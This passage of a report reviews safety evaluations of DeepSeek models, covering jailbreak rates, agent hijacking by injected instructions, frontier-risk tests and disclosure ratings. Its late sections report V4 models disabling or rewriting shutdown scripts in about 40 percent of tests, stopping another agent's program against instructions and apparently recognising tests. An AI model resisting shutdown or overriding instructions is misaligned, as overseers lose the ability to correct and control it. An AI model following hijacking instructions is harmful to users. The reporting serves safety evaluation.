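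| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 80.8 | 45.1 |

Without the system, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9 percent of the jailbreak prompts, and with it, 4.3 percent. The entire reduction came from refusals, which rose from 1.9 to 87.3 percent, while safe answers fell from 12.2 to 8.4 percent. Refusing someone who is trying to extract dangerous instructions is a good outcome, so this is a success for DeepSeek's service. But the system can only remove answers. V3 with the same system still gave safe answers to about half the prompts, because the model itself had produced them.

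The system let through a smaller share of unsafe answers under jailbreaks than on plain questions. This may be because jailbreak prompts contain more of the listed keywords. The first standard also includes an instruction for V3 to look for manipulation. DeepSeek wrote both the keyword list and the underlying questions, so an attacker who used wording it had not anticipated might do better.

Without the system, R1's refusals fell from 5.6 to 1.9 percent, and with the system, its unsafe answers fell. This contradicts DeepSeek's statement that every model became more likely both to give unsafe answers and to refuse. DeepSeek illustrated the decline in safe answers with Claude, whose share fell by 33.8 points. R1's share fell by 57 points without the system, the largest drop in the table.

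DeepSeek also argued that open models are more vulnerable because people run them without a risk control system, but this doesn't explain R1's result. Qwen2.5 is also open, and its unsafe rate of 29.7 percent was slightly lower than GPT-4o's. V3 has the same base model as R1, and without risk control it gave unsafe answers to 36.4 percent of the prompts. The way DeepSeek trained R1 to reason is a more likely cause, though DeepSeek ran no experiment to separate the possible causes.

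The jailbreak results also undermine the ethics statement's comparison of R1 with GPT-4o. The two models scored similarly on plain questions and across 50 languages, but under jailbreaks R1's unsafe rate was nearly three times GPT-4o's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because the scores for other companies' models include any filters they use. It is still the relevant comparison for people choosing between OpenAI's service and a downloaded copy of R1.

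### Frontier risks

None of these tests measured frontier risks. The in-house set includes 40 cybercrime questions across both languages, but they test whether R1 gives an unacceptable answer, not whether it could carry out an attack. DeepSeek reported no tests of how much R1 could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or of whether it could copy itself or evade human control.

The omission is striking because Guo and colleagues had warned that better reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable. To test that, they would have needed experts to judge whether R1's plans would work, because a label of safe or unsafe doesn't distinguish a vague plan from a usable one. They also reported no safety tests of the smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1, or of retrained versions of R1, even though they had warned about retraining.

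A commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which its author discusses in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, lists "limited safety evaluations" among the R1 paper's faults. This is a fair criticism of the range of subjects the evaluations covered, but DeepSeek published enough detail on content safety for readers to find the problems in its conclusions.

DeepSeek may have tested for frontier risks in private. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, relying on anonymous sourcing, reported that the company had evaluated its models for such risks, including self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities. Chang and Hsiao repeated the report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. They added that details of the evaluation's scope and timing were unavailable and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek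 had failed, and they linked the secrecy to Beijing's caution about information on AI risks.

If the report is right, DeepSeek took these dangers seriously enough to test for them, so lack of interest does not explain why its published safety report left them out. But without the methods or results, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were demanding or whether any model failed them. DeepSeek had promised in December 2024 to disclose its models' risks.

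### Safety in later releases

DeepSeek published its next major technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, in December 2025, less than three months after the *Nature* paper. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, found no mention of safety evaluations before release anywhere in the model's documentation. It allowed that DeepSeek might have run such tests without publishing them, but said that skipping them would be "extremely irresponsible". Its reason was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices develop bioweapons. Those companies can put safeguards around models that stay on their servers, while DeepSeek was publishing the weights of a model that nearly matched theirs.

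According to the V3.2 report, DeepSeek trained the model partly on human preferences, combining "human alignment" with reasoning and agent tasks in one stage of reinforcement learning. It also trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data. Speciale is an obvious candidate for a separate safety test because the reasoning model R1 had given far more unsafe answers under jailbreaks than V3.

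*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no section on safety either. Its evaluation sections cover knowledge, reasoning, code, long documents, Chinese writing, search and office work. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and merged their abilities into one model. The specialties it names include mathematics, coding, agents and instruction following but not safety, though one of the unnamed specialists could have covered it.

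DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is about three to six months behind the world's best models. It also built V4 to work as an agent over long tasks, so the cyberattack and self-replication tests missing from the R1 report matter more for V4 than they did for R1. The company calls V4 a preview, so a safety report may follow, as one did with R1. So far, R1 is the only one of these models with a published safety report and the only one DeepSeek submitted to a journal, which suggests that the report was due more to the reviewers than to any company policy.

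## What outside testers found in DeepSeek's models

Outsiders can test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission, by downloading the weights or paying for access. The first widely reported test results came out on 31 January 2025, more than seven months before DeepSeek published its own safety results for R1.

### R1 in early 2025

Security researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, one of the benchmarks DeepSeek later used. Their software searched for a jailbreak for each request and found one every time, so its success rate across the whole benchmark is probably above 94 percent.

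OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26 percent of the time, according to *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025). SecurityWeek reported that the other models in the comparison ranged from 36 to 96 percent, so R1 did only slightly worse than the next worst model. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Dyos's request for comment.

Cisco had a commercial reason to publicise a bad result for R1. It sells AI Defense, a product that tests and protects AI applications, and in its write-up of the results it urged companies to buy guardrails from third parties. The test was simple, though, and cost less than $50. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety, but it ran no experiment on this, and DeepSeek may just have put less work into safety than its rivals did.

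In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, tested R1 and V3 in Chinese without any jailbreaks. They used CHiSafetyBench, a benchmark they had built around a Chinese government standard for AI services. The benchmark covers discrimination, "violation of values", commercial violations, infringement of rights and the requirements of specific services. "Safety" here includes political positions. For example, one question is about sovereignty over a disputed reef in the South China Sea.

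The first part of the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models recognise risky content. R1 got 71.4 percent right and V3 84.2 percent, while the best of ten other Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, got 91.1 percent. The second part tests how models respond to risky questions. R1 refused 67.6 percent of them and V3 59.8 percent. The testers judged none of R1's answers harmful and 0.43 percent of V3's. R1 refused 94 percent of the questions in the "values" category but only 32 percent of those on discrimination.

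The harm rate of zero is doubtful, because one of the paper's own examples of a bad answer is R1 supplying ways to practise age discrimination. DeepSeek counted 19.7 percent of R1's answers on discrimination as unsafe when the risk control system was off, though it used a different judge and its own questions. Zhang and colleagues had an interest in showing that their benchmark was useful, but they warned that their choice of questions and scoring rules could bias the results.

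Cisco's 100 percent attack success rate is compatible with the average of 95.0 out of 100 that DeepSeek later published for R1 on six safety benchmarks, because DeepSeek tested the model with the risk control system on and didn't try to jailbreak it. With that system off, R1 scored 35.0 on HarmBench, so it failed most of the requests even without jailbreaks.

Cisco also counted a request as a failure if its software found any jailbreak that worked. DeepSeek instead paired its questions with jailbreaks at random, and got unsafe answers 85.9 percent of the time. If attempts were independent and each succeeded at that rate, at least one of three would succeed 99.7 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but searching for a jailbreak that works will still find more failures than trying one at random.

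### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. On 30 September 2025, it released a comparison of DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

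R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions divert an agent from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Neither the Cisco test nor DeepSeek's own R1 report examined hijacking, which can harm users who have done nothing wrong.

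CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI's test rewards nearly the opposite of what CHiSafetyBench does, so a developer that must satisfy Chinese regulators would find it hard to do well on both.

The US government had an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". NIST presented the work as part of securing American leadership in AI. However, CAISI's jailbreak result was close to the one DeepSeek had published two weeks earlier for the original R1 without its filter. The two tests used different questions and different versions of R1, but in both, the model's training offered little protection against an attacker.

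In its next evaluation of a DeepSeek model, in April 2026, CAISI ran V4-Pro on rented servers and measured only capability and cost. It reported no tests of jailbreaks, hijacking or political bias (CAISI, 2026), so the evaluation cannot show whether V4-Pro was safer than the models CAISI had criticised in September 2025.

It did include one measure relevant to frontier risks, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. V4-Pro solved an estimated 32 percent, the same as OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. Overall, CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. Not all of CAISI's later findings favoured American models. It found V4-Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more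 expensive than comparable American ones.

### V4-Pro under attack

FAR.AI, an American research group that specialises in finding weaknesses in AI systems, tested V4-Pro's safeguards in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. When the testers attacked its safeguards, it gave harmful help between 98 and 100 percent of the time in every domain, and it remained almost as capable in biology, chemistry and coding. One of the weaknesses had been public since V3.2, the previous model, and DeepSeek had not fixed it.

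Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, the paid interface developers use to run the model on DeepSeek's servers. Either the risk control system did not cover the API or it failed to stop these attacks. Either way, customers cannot assume that the 4.3 percent figure DeepSeek reported for R1 holds everywhere DeepSeek runs the model.

The table compares the percentage of harmful or unsafe answers in these tests. The questions, attacks and judges differ, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

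| Tester | Model | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, without risk control | R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek, with risk control | R1 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1 | 0 | not tested |
| Cisco | R1 | not tested | 100 |
| NIST | R1-0528 | not tested | 94 |
| Struppek and colleagues | V4-Pro | 0 | 98–100 |

V4-Pro looks much better than R1 at refusing dangerous requests when they are made directly, but no better at resisting jailbreaks. DeepSeek seems to have taught the later model to recognise dangerous requests without making its refusals much harder to break.

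### Frontier risks

A jailbreak test shows whether a model will help an attacker, but the danger also depends on what the model can do. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to measure the capabilities of 18 models, including DeepSeek's V3-0324 and R1-0528. The lab also used the tests to demonstrate the risk framework it had just written with Concordia AI.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab sorted models into three zones for each risk. Developers can release green models with routine monitoring. Yellow models need stronger protections and controlled deployment, and developers should suspend development or release of red models. The lab found that no model reached the red zone for any risk, and that all stayed in the green zone for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research, in which a model secretly pursues a different goal from the one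 its developers set.

Those findings cover both DeepSeek models. The others apply to "most" models or to "certain reasoning models", so they do not establish how DeepSeek's models were rated. Most models were rated yellow for persuasion and manipulation, and a few reasoning models were rated yellow for self-replication or deception. The laboratory could not rule out a yellow rating for most models on biological and chemical risks. R1-0528, a reasoning model, had the highest score of any open model on GAIA, a test of agent tasks, at 50.3 percent. A yellow rating is therefore plausible for R1-0528 but not proven.

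A yellow rating would be awkward for DeepSeek in any case, because controlled deployment is impossible once a model's weights are public.

The laboratory's next version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models from companies including Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and OpenAI, but none from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3.2 had been available since December when testing closed on 31 January 2026. The study found that newer reasoning models had generally become much better at persuasion, which may well be true of DeepSeek's models too.

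### Shutdown tests in late 2026

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested V4.1 Flash-1017, a DeepSeek model released that month. The group ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent, including whether it exceeds its instructions or evades oversight. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several areas, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

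When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The figure fell to 2 percent when the model had explicit instructions to allow shutdown. In another long task, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that agent.

The fall to 2 percent suggests that the model was mostly treating shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task, and that a clear instruction usually overrides this. A careful operator can add the instruction, but many people will run the model without thinking to do so. V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release.

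Fangcun warned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. The real rate of interference could be higher than measured if this made the model behave better, or lower if the model treated the shutdown as part of a game. Fangcun said it had received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Fangcun works with other developers and helped Tencent test its Hy4 model in November. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Fangcun's findings.

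A month later, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had paid for. The assessment compares the August version of V4-Pro with the April version and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, most of which DeepSeek had left out of its R1 report.

Concordia found the August version much safer than the April one, and less capable of causing harm than the best open and closed models in all five areas. The August version could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences, skills that have both harmless and dangerous uses. It was worse than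 the April version at manipulating people covertly because its attempts were easier to spot.

In Concordia AI's tests, the model showed limited ability to copy or improve itself. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. The 40 percent figure is close to the 39 percent Fangcun found for a different V4 model. Because two groups found the same problem, it is less likely to be a quirk of one test, though Concordia AI also saw frequent signs that the model recognised its shutdown test as a test.

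Adaptive jailbreaks, which adjust to the model's responses, lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. As with R1, anyone who downloads the model and runs it without guardrails gets weaker protection.

DeepSeek paid Concordia for the tests, an obvious conflict of interest that Concordia tried to limit. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block the findings. Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, and it published the unflattering shutdown result. It still has reasons to want DeepSeek as a client and to want its own methods to become standard. In a risk policy posted in December 2026, DeepSeek based its red lines on the framework Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*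 (2026).

Stan reported that DeepSeek did not answer the *South China Morning Post*'s questions about the test. But commissioning the test was a more substantial response than a comment would have been, because DeepSeek could not stop Concordia from publishing bad results.

### Ratings of disclosure

Two indexes rate how much DeepSeek discloses, not how safe its models are. Publishing R1's jailbreak results, for example, made DeepSeek more transparent but did not make R1 harder to jailbreak.

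Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 awards a point for each item a developer discloses. DeepSeek earned four points on the first 15 items, which concern training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Two were for explaining which models generated its synthetic data and why. The assessors noted that the *Nature* paper had clarified which models it used, so peer review seems to have improved DeepSeek's disclosure about data as well as safety. The other two points were for describing in general terms how and why it cleans its data, including filters for hate speech, pornography and violence.

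DeepSeek did not earn the point for explaining how it does that cleaning, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the cleaning removes dangerous material. Stanford CRFM also faulted it for not naming its main data sources or its web crawler, and for giving no information about the pay, location and protection of the people who produce its data. Someone had asked DeepSeek for the crawler's name on GitHub, where it publishes its code, and received no answer.

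The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F in its latest AI Safety Index, which rates safety practices as well as disclosure. The institute complained that DeepSeek had no published safety framework. A document that DeepSeek posted on 3 December 2026 could have partly answered that complaint, but Guancha found the next day that the policy was no longer on the company's website.
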